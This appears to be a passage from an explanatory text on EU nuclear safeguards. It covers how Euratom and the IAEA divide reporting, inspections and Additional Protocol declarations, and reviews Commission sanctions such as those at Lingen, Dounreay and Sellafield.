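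Every six months the IAEA also sends the Commission a statement of what each area should hold, according to the reports it has received. If a report is missing, the statement won't match the Commission's records. When the IAEA wants something explained, it asks the Commission rather than the operator.

The results of the yearly count, including the 12-kilogram gap in the example, follow the same route. Design information also goes through the Commission, which examines it jointly with the IAEA. If the Commission considers a drawing particularly sensitive, it can keep it on its own premises and let IAEA staff study it there.

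The Commission passes on less than it receives in two cases. Its accounting reports to the IAEA leave out the ore that mine operators declare to it in Luxembourg, because the agreement does not cover mining or ore processing. It also filters operators' special reports of possible losses. It must alert the IAEA only if the Commission itself believes there may have been a loss and the amount exceeds a limit the two bodies have set. It must also report a failed barrier that would let someone remove material.

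This gives the Commission considerable influence over what the IAEA knows, but the agreement lets IAEA inspectors check the reports against the operator's own records at the plant. If the Commission changed or omitted a figure, by mistake or on purpose, the report would not match the plant's weighing slips. This check works only for the plants and records that inspectors examine, but the Commission cannot be sure which those will be.

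### Who answers to the IAEA

Euratom is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the states still make the underlying promise to accept safeguards. They must also grant visas and legal immunities to IAEA inspectors. The Community handles nearly all the paperwork. It must supply the design information and every accounting report, notify the IAEA of exports and imports, and negotiate the detailed arrangements for each plant. The Community and the states share a few duties, such as making sure inspectors can do their work.

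Both also have a say in who the inspectors are. The IAEA's Director General proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the Community has 30 days to accept or refuse. A government that feared Soviet inspectors could therefore hope to keep them out. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

The Board can also call on the Community or the state to take an action without delay if it decides that the action is "essential and urgent" for verification, even during a dispute over what the agreement means. If it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report this to all the IAEA's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

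The Board can use the second power whenever the IAEA cannot tell whether anything has been diverted, so a state gains nothing by keeping confused records. Before it acts, the Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have already provided and give the Community or the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. No one can take the Board's finding to the arbitration panel that deals with other disputes.

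The Board can address either of these demands to the Community alone if the Community is at fault, but the heavier penalties can only affect states. The Board may cut off the IAEA's assistance, ask for the return of equipment and material, or suspend a member's rights, and Euratom is not a member of the IAEA. A serious failure by the Commission could therefore lead to penalties for governments that had no control over it.

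### Observers and joint teams

The agreement gives the IAEA three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections cover the period before the detailed arrangements exist, as well as some exports and imports. Routine inspections, by far the most common, give inspectors access to agreed points in the plant and to its records. Special inspections can go beyond these, but the IAEA must first consult the Community and get its agreement to visit other places. Mildenstein writes that member states vehemently resisted special inspections and that the IAEA has rarely used them.

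Routine inspections have a ceiling, measured in inspector-days. One inspector-day is a day on which a single inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. For a factory that handles low-enriched uranium, the formula is:

ceiling = 100 + 0.4 × E

Here E is the stock or the yearly output, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. The hypothetical plant has an E of about 81, so its ceiling is about 132 inspector-days a year. A factory that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, has a ceiling of 30 × √E inspector-days a year or 450, whichever is greater. With 400 kilograms of plutonium, the ceiling would be 600 days. The ceiling for a reactor is 50 days.

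The ceilings on IAEA inspections come from the general model. Under the Protocol, the IAEA and the Commission agree lower figures for each Euratom plant that take account of the Commission's own inspections. These figures bind the IAEA only as long as the Community meets its obligations, which include sending its reports and carrying out the inspections it has promised. If the IAEA thinks the Community has not done so, a Liaison Committee must meet as soon as possible. The committee, made up of officials from both bodies, meets once a year at a high level and more often at a lower one, and technical groups support it.

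Under the Protocol, the Commission plans the inspections in co-operation with the IAEA and tells it in advance what each one will examine. The IAEA decides which to attend. Wherever it can, it must meet its aims by observing the Commission's inspectors, who give it their working papers afterwards. It also receives reports on the inspections it does not attend.

In practice, the IAEA observed Euratom's inspections at plants with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium. According to Mildenstein, it sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, so that they could follow everything their Euratom counterparts were doing. At enrichment plants, and at plants with fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, inspectors from both bodies worked in joint teams.

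Both arrangements used far more staff than the work required. *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995), by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA officials who ran inspections, reports that one uranium fuel factory took 450 of the IAEA's inspector-days a year. Two factories making mixed-oxide fuel, which combines plutonium with uranium, took about 650 and 400. In 1990 the IAEA collected more than 300 samples for analysis in Euratom countries. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assumed that Euratom had collected at least as many, and thought that half the combined total would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

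The effort was also concentrated on fuel factories, which accounted for 60 per cent of it but only seven of the 257 sites that Thorstensen and Chitumbo listed in 1995. This makes some sense, because factory material is loose and staff have to weigh it, whereas a reactor's fuel comes in items that an inspector can count, but it does not explain why two people had to do each job.

### One job, one person

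In September 1991 the Liaison Committee set up a working group, which recommended ending both arrangements. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible, met in Brussels and signed the New Partnership Approach.

Its main principle is "one job, one person". If a task needs one inspector, either body can provide that person, and quality checks allow the other to rely on the result. The two share laboratories, so they need fewer samples. They train inspectors and develop equipment together, and they use cameras and automatic instruments in place of people where they can.

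Each body still has to draw its own conclusion. Blix told the IAEA's Board in June 1992 that its members would accept a genuine partnership but not "a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The IAEA had to have all the necessary information and meet its own goals.

Under the new scheme, an ordinary power reactor has one yearly check of its whole stock and three quarterly interim inspections, plus checks when spent fuel leaves. One inspector from either body can carry out an interim inspection. A Euratom inspector may install or remove the sealed cameras without an IAEA colleague present. Devices on the cameras show where they have been, and staff from both bodies review the recordings together in Luxembourg. A uranium fuel factory like the invented one would have one yearly stock check and no more than five interim inspections.

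Thorstensen and Chitumbo give these figures for the IAEA's inspection effort:

| Site | Before (inspector-days a year) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel factory in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| Mixed-oxide factory, not fully operating by 1995 | 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide factory | 410 (1990–91) | 290 (1993) |
| All sites under the agreement | about 3,000 (1990–91) | about 1,200 |

The fall from 3,000 to 1,200 days overstates the effect of the new approach, because two large plants shut down in the same period. The three factories in the table account for 825 of the 1,800 days saved, and one of them was partly idle. Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not separate the effects of the closures and the reform. The German factory is the clearest evidence for the reform, since they attribute its 86 per cent fall to fewer visits and smaller teams. Their figures cover only the IAEA's inspectors, so they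 do not show whether Euratom's staff took on some of the work.

### What the IAEA gains and loses

An organisation that relies on a partner's inspectors might gain a second check on every plant or lose the independence of its own.

In most countries, the IAEA checks a state's nuclear material against the state's own accounts. In Euratom countries, the accounts come from the European Commission, which national governments do not control and which has already compared them with the accounts of plants in neighbouring countries. To hide material from the IAEA, a government would first have to deceive the Commission.

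The Commission also has a large inspectorate. Södersten reports that it had 161 inspectors in 2014, who carried out 1,234 inspections. The IAEA receives results from inspections it did not attend and can use the time saved elsewhere. In the 1990s it moved resources to the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, where it had much more to find out.

When the IAEA decides how many inspections a plant needs, it must consider how promptly the Community reports, how well the reports agree with the IAEA's own measurements, and how independent the plant operators are of the Community's safeguards. If the Commission's figures were repeatedly wrong, the IAEA would have grounds to send more inspectors.

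However, two conclusions that rely on the same evidence can both be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an inspector who counts fuel assemblies overlooks a dummy one time in ten. Two inspectors who count independently would both miss it only one time in a hundred. If a single inspector counts for both Euratom and the IAEA, the chance stays at one in ten unless the quality checks catch the mistake. Both bodies would also receive the same false count if someone had bribed the inspector.

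The old observation arrangement was never as good as two separate counts, because an IAEA inspector reading the same display as a Euratom colleague would usually have made the same mistake. Ending it saved time and probably sacrificed little independence. The joint teams are a harder case because both bodies took samples, and a second laboratory could have caught the first one's errors. The two bodies now rely more on shared analysis at the plants with the most dangerous material.

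Cameras and seals have to make up for much of what the IAEA lost. If a Euratom inspector installs a camera alone, the IAEA's assurance depends on whether it can detect tampering. In 1995 engineers were still working on a tamper-indicating device for one of the camera systems. The reform was sound in principle, but it depended on equipment that was not all ready when it began.

Some commentators whom Södersten mentions think Euratom is the redundant inspector. The IAEA inspects less in countries with an unquestioned record, and they think Euratom should do the same or stop. That would suit the IAEA's purpose of establishing whether a state is making weapons. But Euratom also has to track what operators do with their material in France and whether promises to suppliers such as Canada are kept, and the IAEA's inspectors would not do that for it.

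### Inspections at a day's notice

The partnership works best when both bodies can plan ahead. Since 2010 the IAEA has gradually brought the Community's non-nuclear states under integrated safeguards, which combine its older checks with newer powers to look for undeclared activities. World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal* quoted the EU's energy commissioner, Andris Piebalgs, who promised "less prescriptive, more customised" checks once the IAEA had enough confidence in a country. A Euratom inspector told Mildenstein that regular interim visits had become less frequent and that random inspections had made planning harder.

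Under the 1973 agreement, the IAEA must normally give a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. It may also carry out some routine inspections at random, without notice.

Euratom has to take part in one kind of IAEA inspection, the short-notice random inspection, which the IAEA announces only 24 to 48 hours ahead. In that time the Commission has to find an available inspector and get them to a plant that may be at the other end of the continent, so it keeps staff on standby. Mildenstein adds that the standby system works only if the IAEA supplies further information. The IAEA has a reason to share little, because the more people know where an inspection is likely, the less of a surprise it will be.

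Mildenstein doubts that the agreement allows the IAEA to apply "one job, one person" without Euratom's involvement, and urges caution. The Protocol supports her view on routine inspections, because it requires the two bodies to co-ordinate them, expressly including unannounced ones, and states that the IAEA's inspections take place simultaneously with the Community's. IAEA inspectors may do more than observe if an urgent and unforeseeable need arises, but that exception applies to what they do during an inspection and does not clearly allow them to arrive alone.

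An IAEA lawyer could reasonably reply that the agreement gives the IAEA both a right and a duty to ensure that safeguards apply, and that its power to inspect without notice would be of little use if it had to wait for a partner. The rule on simultaneous inspections also depends on the Community carrying out the inspections it has agreed to, so if no Euratom inspector can arrive in time, the IAEA could argue that the rule no longer applies. Mildenstein works for the Commission, which would lose influence if the IAEA regularly inspected alone, but the wording she relies on is plain enough.

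Practice has already gone further than Mildenstein's reading. Euratom inspectors took part in 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021, some of them with the IAEA and at its request. The IAEA also carried out some unannounced inspections alone, without telling the Commission beforehand. The papers describing the partnership's working methods are not legal documents, and the lower-level Liaison Committee approves them. Mildenstein argues that the formal arrangements for each plant should prevail if they conflict with these papers, but she knows of no such conflict so far.

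## The Additional Protocol: declarations shared between the Commission and the states

The reports and joint inspections under the 1973 agreement deal with declared material. The weakness in this became clear in 1991, when inspectors discovered after the Gulf War that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, even though it had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Södersten explains that the programme mainly used undeclared material at undeclared locations.

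### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Inspectors can confirm that a declaration is correct without knowing whether it is complete. The invented fuel plant from the earlier sections was 12 kilograms of uranium short in 2032, which was within its measurement error, so inspectors could reasonably accept its books as correct. Suppose the same company also enriched smuggled uranium in a rented warehouse 50 kilometres away. The plant's books would balance just as well, because only uranium taken from the plant itself could leave a gap in them.

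Hiding material already breached the 1973 agreement, in which the states accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, but the IAEA lacked the means to discover such a breach. Its routine inspectors saw only declared plants, and Mildenstein writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin that the rarity of special inspections contributed to the weaknesses that later came to light. Besides Iraq, she mentions North Korea, whose initial declaration contained inconsistencies, and South Africa, which dismantled the nuclear weapons it had built in secret and joined the treaty. The IAEA then had to establish whether South Africa had declared everything.

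### What the Protocol adds

The IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, and Euratom's members signed their version in 1998. The European Commission's *Additional Protocol* (1999), published in the EU's Official Journal, lists the parties as 13 states without nuclear weapons, Euratom and the IAEA. All of them had to ratify it before it could take effect. Finland ratified it in 2000, but it did not take effect until 30 April 2004. A separate protocol for France took effect on the same day.

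Under the Protocol, the IAEA also learns about research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make specialised nuclear equipment, trade in such equipment, uranium mines, and every building on a nuclear site. No single item proves anything, but the IAEA can compare them. If a country's mines produce about 100 tonnes of uranium a year and its declared plants and exports account for only 60, the IAEA has a reason to ask about the rest. The production figures are estimates, so a gap of a few tonnes would mean little.

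The IAEA's inspectors also gain wider rights of entry, known as complementary access. They can visit any place on a nuclear site, decommissioned plants, and other locations that a state has declared under the Protocol. In some cases they have to give only two hours' notice, or less. They can also take environmental samples, for example by wiping a surface and testing the cloth for traces of uranium or plutonium. If a laboratory has declared only natural uranium, a few particles of highly enriched uranium found there would require an explanation.

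### Where Euratom's powers stop

Euratom's safeguards apply to nuclear material. The European Commission's 2025 regulation covers anyone who sets up or runs an installation for producing, storing, disposing of or otherwise using it. A firm that makes parts for uranium enrichment centrifuges but never handles uranium is not an operator under the regulation, and neither is a university group that studies enrichment on a computer. The Protocol covers both, and Mildenstein concludes that it extends to areas that the Euratom Treaty does not provide for and where the Community has no competence.

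It is less clear whether Euratom's powers extend to hidden nuclear material, and Mildenstein finds plausible arguments on both sides. The treaty tells the Community to make certain that nuclear materials are not diverted, without limiting this to declared materials, and gives its inspectors wide access. But the founders did not design Euratom as a classic non-proliferation body. The treaty also defines diversion by reference to the uses operators have declared, which suggests that there must first be a declaration.

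The argument for Euratom's powers is strongest at plants the Commission already supervises, where the operator must account for all its material and breaks the rules by leaving any out. Mildenstein describes a case in which IAEA inspectors, using complementary access in a member state, found nuclear material that was missing from the operator's books. The operator had reported it as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, but it was still on the site, in inadequate storage. The IAEA took no enforcement measures against the state. The Commission, which has powers over operators that the IAEA lacks, issued a warning in June 2021.

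The case is good evidence that the two systems complement each other, as Mildenstein argues. It is weaker evidence that the Protocol can expose a secret programme, because she doubts that the case involved diversion. The material was also on a site the inspectors already knew, which made it much easier to find than it would have been in a hidden warehouse.

### Who declares what

The Protocol divides the declarations between the states and the Community, for which the Commission acts. This is the division as Mildenstein sets it out:

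| Subject | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | State |
| Operating activities relevant to safeguards, at plants and at small holders | State |
| Manufacture of listed nuclear equipment | State |
| Exports and imports of listed equipment | State |
| Plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | State |
| Uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore | Community |
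| Uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Community |
| Material exempt from safeguards | Community |
| Buildings on nuclear sites | Both |
| More radioactive waste no longer under safeguards | Both |

The Community mostly declares nuclear material, which operators already report to the Commission. Mine operators, for example, have long reported to its staff in Luxembourg. The states mostly declare things that the Commission has no power to ask about, but they also declare the operating activities of nuclear plants, even though the Commission supervises the plants.

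Some of the Community's duties have thresholds. It must declare impure uranium at any location with more than 10 tonnes, and stocks of between 1 and 10 tonnes if the states in the Protocol together have more than 10. The Community would not have to declare a warehouse with 2 tonnes if it held the only such stock in these states, but if twelve states had one such warehouse each, it would have to declare all twelve. Thorium has a similar rule, with 20 tonnes in place of 10.

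### Side letters

A state that has always left safeguards to Euratom may not have an office that collects information on research laboratories and equipment makers. The Protocol allows such a state to send the Commission a "side letter" entrusting it with part of the state's declarations.

In 2018 Södersten counted eleven states that had signed a side letter, fewer than half of Euratom's 26 members without nuclear weapons, but she did not list them. She names Austria, Sweden and Finland among the states that had not signed one. These three report some of the data directly to the IAEA and remain responsible for its accuracy, as does France under its own protocol.

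If a firm that makes centrifuge parts is in Sweden, the Swedish state declares it to the IAEA, and the declaration need not go through the Commission. If the firm is in a side-letter state, the Commission collects the data and sends it to the IAEA. This saves the state some administration and gives the Commission information that it would otherwise have no right to demand.

A side letter transfers work to the Commission but very little power. The regulation still does not apply to the firm, so if the firm ignored a request from the Commission, the state would probably have to compel it under national law. Mildenstein calls the Community a "mere information broker" in this area and thinks the letters do not change its subordinate role. Germany depends entirely on Euratom's inspectors, but Södersten points out that a state that hands control to another body must still answer to the IAEA. The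 declarations therefore remain the states' own even when the Commission sends them, whereas operators themselves owe the monthly accounts to the Commission. Governments also gained a seat for this purpose on the Liaison Committee, which previously included only the Commission and the IAEA.

### One site, three parties

The description of a nuclear site is an example of a declaration shared between the European Commission and the states. Article 6 of the Commission's regulation sets out the procedure.

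Suppose the hypothetical fuel plant has grown. Its site now contains the factory, a uranium store, a closed pilot workshop where the company once made fuel, and a building rented by another firm, which shares the plant's services and makes equipment on the Protocol's list. The Commission and the state decide the site's boundary together, so the operator cannot draw it to leave a building out. The pilot workshop remains part of the site although its uranium is gone. The rented building is also part of the site if the state has identified what the firm makes there.

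The state names a site representative, which can be a person, a company or a public body. The representative gathers the information, fills in a form and files it electronically with the Commission. The first site description is due within 120 days of the Protocol taking effect in a country. The representative updates it by 1 April each year and must answer any request for further details within 15 days. The operator's declaration of the plant's technical characteristics is a separate document.

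The representative is responsible only for collecting the information and filing it on time. The operator is responsible for making sure the description is correct and complete, except for buildings without nuclear material, where the state is responsible. If the form describes the closed workshop wrongly, the Commission can hold the operator to account, as long as the workshop still counts as one of the operator's installations. If the form wrongly describes the rented building as a furniture store, the error falls outside Euratom's powers and the state is responsible, even though it neither owns the building nor wrote the form.

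A "site" can span several locations. A country's small holders of nuclear material, such as university laboratories, may together count as one site if the country has grouped them under a national authority. A site can also include buildings that contain no nuclear material, such as those with hot cells, which are heavily shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive objects by remote control. The IAEA has an interest in where hot cells are because they can be used to extract plutonium from spent fuel.

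### Finland, Sweden and Germany

The regulation lets states choose their site representatives, and they have chosen differently. In Finland and Sweden, according to Södersten, the national safeguards authority represents every site. The Finnish authority checks that the operators' declarations are correct and complete, then submits them to the Commission and the IAEA. It also carries out its own inspections, similar to those of the two international bodies. The Swedish authority inspects less often and concentrates on auditing how each plant keeps track of its material.

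Germany has no such authority, keeps no national accounts and carries out no national inspections. Operators appoint their own representative for each facility. A section of the economics ministry helps operators interpret the rules. The regional governments, which license the plants, receive copies of the operators' reports to the Commission.

In Finland, a site description therefore passes through an office that does not run the plant, a step Germany does not require. This should make it easier to catch omissions before the form leaves the country, especially about buildings for which the state is responsible, but it also costs more. Södersten did not measure how many errors either system catches, so the advantage is plausible but untested.

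She traces the difference to history. Germany was a founding member, and Euratom's inspectors were at work before the IAEA required states to have accounting systems. Euratom once asked Germany whether it wanted its own authority, and Germany declined. Sweden and Finland already had theirs when they joined in 1995, and both attached a declaration to their accession treaty that the duties of the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained a national responsibility. Södersten notes that such declarations have only political force. But the Swedes had a practical concern about who would be responsible if Euratom did its job badly and material went missing. Euratom was sceptical at first about the Swedes keeping their authority, but relations later improved.

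The same histories affect who accompanies the inspectors. Swedish officials must attend the IAEA's visits under the Protocol, but decide case by case whether to join Euratom's. Finnish officials must attend both. German law requires Euratom officials to be present whenever the IAEA inspects. If that includes complementary access, Euratom will find the requirement hard to meet at two hours' notice unless one of its inspectors is already on site.

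### Judging each state as a whole

With the wider declarations, the IAEA can try to reach its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. For a state with only the older kind of agreement, it can conclude only that nobody has diverted the declared material. Only states for which the IAEA has reached the broader conclusion qualify for integrated safeguards, which combine the older checks with the newer powers.

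The IAEA decides on the mixture by drawing up a plan for each country, called a state-level approach. The plan is based on the country's nuclear industry and research as a whole, how well the government cooperates, and what the IAEA has learned there. It is an internal document and creates no new legal powers.

Euratom treats its members' territory as one area, within which most shipments between countries need no advance notice. But the IAEA needs to know what each country has, so it has to treat a shipment from Belgium to Germany as a move across a border. The Protocol therefore requires the Community to report certain transfers between its members.

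The plans also lead to different treatment of similar facilities. Suppose two member states have identical fuel factories, but only one state can also enrich uranium. That state could turn its factory's product into bomb material in fewer steps, so the IAEA might watch the factory more closely. The two operators would then have the same duties to the Commission but see different numbers of IAEA inspectors. Södersten notes that the IAEA must differentiate between states without discriminating, and that some of its members have opposed the concept. Mildenstein wants the Commission to check carefully that differences in results between states are not discriminatory.

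Mildenstein also asks whether the New Partnership Approach, under which the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates share tasks, can survive the move to state-level plans. She thinks it can, because the partnership concerns operators and the plans concern states. The IAEA can hardly carry out the 1973 agreement without the Community, while judging a state as a whole falls outside the Community's powers. This division makes sense in law, but the two overlap in practice because a state-level plan also affects how often inspectors visit declared plants, where the Protocol to the 1973 agreement requires the IAEA to coordinate with Euratom. Mildenstein accepts that the IAEA and Euratom will have to reconsider some of their working arrangements.

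## What happened when operators broke the rules

Euratom's inspectors must report every breach they find to the European Commission. The treaty allows the Commission to impose sanctions but does not require it to. The Commission has separate powers over companies and governments, and a fast procedure for cases where someone refuses to let inspectors in.

### The Commission's powers

Article 83 of the European Union's consolidated Euratom Treaty lists the sanctions the Commission can impose on a company, in order of severity:

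- a warning;
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help;
- administration for up to four months by a person or board that the Commission and the government choose together;
- the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

Euratom's sanctions do not include fines, whereas the Commission can fine AI developers under the EU AI Act. Without fines, there is a wide gap between the mildest sanctions and the harshest. A warning costs a company nothing directly, and the loss of benefits hurts only a company that receives some. Placing a company under administration puts outsiders in charge of part of the business, and a power station that lost its fuel would have to shut down.

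A government has no veto over a warning. It could block administration, however, by refusing to agree on who should run it.

A company can appeal against any of these sanctions to the Court of Justice. The appeal suspends the sanction, although appeals against Commission decisions do not normally have that effect. The Court can lift the suspension if the Commission or a member state concerned asks it to.

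If a government is at fault, the Commission acts under Article 82. It issues a directive ordering that government to end the breach by a set date, and informs the Council. If the government misses the date, the Commission or any member state concerned can take it directly to the Court.

If someone opposes an inspection, Article 81 gives the Court's President three days to rule on the Commission's request for an order. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can order the inspection itself in writing and seek the President's approval afterwards.

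The Commission has no police force to enforce these measures. Once it has an order for an inspection, national authorities must make sure that the inspectors get in. Member states must also ensure that companies comply with sanctions and, where necessary, correct their violations. A decision requiring a company to surrender material can be enforced in the member states through national procedures. Operators report to the Commission and only have to tell their governments what they reported, but the Commission needs those governments' help if an operator refuses to obey.

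### Uranium in containers marked "empty"

The European Commission has placed a company under administration once. That company was Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-west Germany. The factory regularly received uranium from its parent company in Richland, Washington, and normally sent the containers back empty. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) reports that some went back with uranium inside.

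On 8 May 1990 staff moved a pallet with two containers out of the store to remove one box of uranium. They left the pallet outside by mistake, close to the empty containers, and forgot about it. The two containers on the pallet still held three boxes weighing 147 kilograms in all, with uranium enriched to 2.7 or 3.95 per cent.

Three days later another employee loaded the pallet on to an ordinary goods lorry with a shipment of 72 empty containers. The man in charge noticed labels warning of radioactive material, but he assumed the containers on the pallet were empty because they were standing among empty ones. He replaced the warnings with labels marking the containers as empty. The lorry took them to Luxembourg's airport, and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle. They reached Richland by road on 15 May, and a routine radiation check there showed that they were not empty. Their seals showed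 that nobody had removed any uranium on the way.

Nobody at Lingen had noticed that the uranium was gone until Richland called that day. The company told the Commission's safeguards staff the next day.

The Commission found that the company had not recorded the change in its stock in its accounts or operating records, and had exported uranium without advance notice. The carrier could not issue the required receipt because nobody had told it what it was carrying.

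The general duty to give notice applied only to exports above one effective kilogram, and this shipment came to about 0.19 effective kilograms even counting the full weight of the boxes as uranium. It breached the notice rule because the rules the Commission had written for this one plant, dating from 1985, required notice of smaller exports too.

### Why a warning was not enough

The Commission accepted that the export was an accident. The latest annual count had found that the records and the material differed by only about 0.1 per cent of the stock. But the Commission considered the breach too serious for a warning, because it attached particular importance to controlling exports and because this uranium "could very easily be further enriched". The mistakes had happened in routine work with no second check, and the plant intended to go on shipping containers. The Commission concluded that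 only placing the company under administration would ensure that it met its obligations. It did not discuss whether withdrawing benefits would have been enough.

The administrators dealt only with safeguards. They were to check the company's internal rules, change them if necessary and supervise how staff applied them. For that purpose they could see every document, enter every office and give any instruction to managers or staff. The company remained responsible under national and international law.

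Germany agreed in a letter of 15 August. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* put Etienne Van der Stricht in charge, with two deputies, from 21 August to 21 December.

### The company's appeal

On 6 October, six weeks into the administration, the company asked the Court of Justice to annul both decisions. The appeal suspended the sanction, so in November the Commission asked the Court to order immediate enforcement. The Court's order of 7 December, *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), sets out both sides' arguments.

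The company argued that it had already solved the problem. Officials from Lower Saxony's environment ministry had visited on 29 May and ordered tighter security, and the company had complied at once. It had also decided to mark emptied boxes and to check for radiation whenever staff loaded empty containers. The Commission said it needed the administrators to help set up a computerised monitoring system. The company replied that the system was less important than the Commission claimed and had been due to start working in October anyway. It suggested the Commission could have sent inspectors instead of administrators.

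In the company's favour, the factory had received more than 350 consignments from Richland since 1979 and had returned the empty containers each time without making this mistake. The Court gave more weight to the fact that the company had not known the uranium was missing and had learned of the export from others. By then the company no longer opposed letting the administration run its full four months, and the Court ordered immediate enforcement with two weeks of it left.

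This easy outcome does not show how the sanction would work against a company that resisted. The European Court of Justice did not decide the appeal, *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, until 21 January 1993, more than two years after the administrators had finished. If the Court had refused immediate enforcement, the appeal could have delayed a four-month sanction for over two years.

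The judgment upheld the Commission. Mildenstein cites it in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin to show that the Commission can act against past breaches as well as continuing ones. This mattered at Lingen, where the uranium had been found within a week and the company had already changed its procedures. If the Commission could punish only continuing breaches, a company could avoid sanctions by correcting its mistakes after they were noticed.

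### A milder sanction at Dounreay

The European Commission's next sanction, in 1992, was a warning to the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, over its site at Dounreay in northern Scotland, where a plant recovered uranium from scrap, ash and other residues. *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) describes breaches that lasted for months.

After a stock count in March 1991, Euratom's inspectors told the operator that it was moving uranium without recording it. The operator modified the plant in August, but the unrecorded transfers continued, and the inspectors complained again. A count completed on 30 November showed an "unacceptably high" amount of material unaccounted for. Investigators found uranium in tanks that nobody had measured, doubtful weights for slag and sweepings, and material that staff had left out of the count.

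The operator stopped the plant on 4 December. Its own inquiry and a fresh count both reduced the gap considerably, until it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The Commission concluded that it could not establish any diversion, but it found significant deficiencies in the operator's measurements and accounts.

The Commission imposed a milder sanction at Dounreay than at Lingen, even though the failures at Dounreay continued for months despite two complaints from inspectors. At Lingen, a single chain of mistakes lasted a week, and the company reported it within a day of finding out. The Commission gave the Dounreay operator credit for investigating the gap and stopping the plant, and took into account how hard such mixed material is to measure. The most important factor was that the plant was closed, so there was no immediate danger of another breach.

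In both decisions, the Commission said the deciding criterion was the seriousness of the breach, but in practice it also considered whether the plant was running and the mistake could happen again. This is sensible if the aim is prevention, but it lets an operator reduce its sanction by shutting down a plant it would have had to repair anyway.

The warning also required the operator to report on its repairs at least two weeks before the plant resumed normal work, and on the new accounting system within a month afterwards. If the operator failed to send the second report or to correct the faults, the Commission would consider a further sanction.

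### Sellafield's pond: an order to the government

Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, stored and reprocessed spent nuclear fuel. One of its ponds, B30, held fuel from Britain's early Magnox reactors. An Irish Times opinion article, *BNFL still to address worries of EU*, described the pond as 50 years old and closed since 1992, with an estimated 1.3 tonnes of plutonium in it. A 3 per cent error in that estimate would be 39 kilograms of plutonium.

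Euratom's inspectors lacked both the measurements and the reliable records needed for material accountancy. They could not work out how much fuel was in the pond because radiation around it was high and the water was murky, and the Commission considered the operator's records unsatisfactory.

In 2004 the Commission issued a directive under Article 82 ordering the British government to submit a plan for the pond by the beginning of June. Loyola de Palacio, the commissioner responsible, complained that the operator had done nothing concrete about a problem "known for a long time". The Irish Times reported in *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines* that a British government spokesman expressed surprise that the Commission had used this procedure. Britain could be fined only if it lost in Court and then ignored the judgment.

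Later that year the full Commission considered legal action. The Irish Times' *BNFL may face EU action today* described the target as Sellafield's operators, but an Article 82 case is against the state. In September the Eurosceptic blog EU Referendum (2004) quoted a Guardian report that the Commission had decided to prosecute the British government and that its inspectors had been trying for four years to verify the pond's contents. It is unclear how the case ended.

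The Commission had good reason to pursue the government. A warning to the operator, British Nuclear Fuels, would not have cleared the water. Cleaning up an old pond full of radioactive fuel takes years and a great deal of money, and the government, which owned the company, could pay for the work.

### Sellafield's accounts: a warning to the company

In February 2006 the European Commission acted under Article 83 against the company itself, by then called British Nuclear Group Sellafield. The published summary, *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006*, covers accounting and reporting procedures at the site, including its THORP plant, which separated uranium and plutonium from spent fuel. The Commission did not find that any material had been lost or diverted.

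A Commission spokesman told edie, an environmental news site, that Sellafield had not sent all the required information on time or reported technical changes to the plant. Inspectors had also found in February 2005 that nearly 30 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for, but edie reported that this had not directly prompted the Commission's warning. Measurement error alone could produce a gap that size, because the plant handled 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 0.3 per cent. Late or incomplete records there could therefore hide a large loss.

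The Irish Times reported in *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* that the company had four months to correct the faults and another six to prove that the corrections worked. According to the published summary, the four months began on the date of publication. The summary did not appear in the Official Journal until 19 September 2006. If that is the date meant, the company had until July 2007, 17 months after the decision, to provide its final proof.

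The company said it was working closely with Euratom's inspectors. If it failed to show that it had improved, the Commission could take further legal action against it. In the separate dispute over the pond, the Commission's next step was to take the British government to Court.

### The list of sanctions

Mildenstein lists eight sanction decisions against operators:

| Year | Operator | Country | Sanction | Official Journal |
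|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Advanced Nuclear Fuels, Lingen | Germany | Administration | Published |
| 1992 | UK Atomic Energy Authority, Dounreay | United Kingdom | Warning | Published |
| 1994 | Escuela Técnica Superior | Spain | Warning | Published |
| 1994 | ATUE, Cadarache | France | Warning | Not published |
| 1996 | Jenson Tungsten | United Kingdom | Warning | Published |
| 1997 | Enusa, Juzbado | Spain | Warning | Published |
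| 2005 | UK Atomic Energy Authority, Harwell | United Kingdom | Warning | Not published |
| 2006 | British Nuclear Group, Sellafield | United Kingdom | Warning | Summary published |

Her list has no decisions before 1990, when the treaty had been in force for 32 years. The European Commission (2007) reported that it had warned one operator in 2006, which matches her entry for Sellafield.

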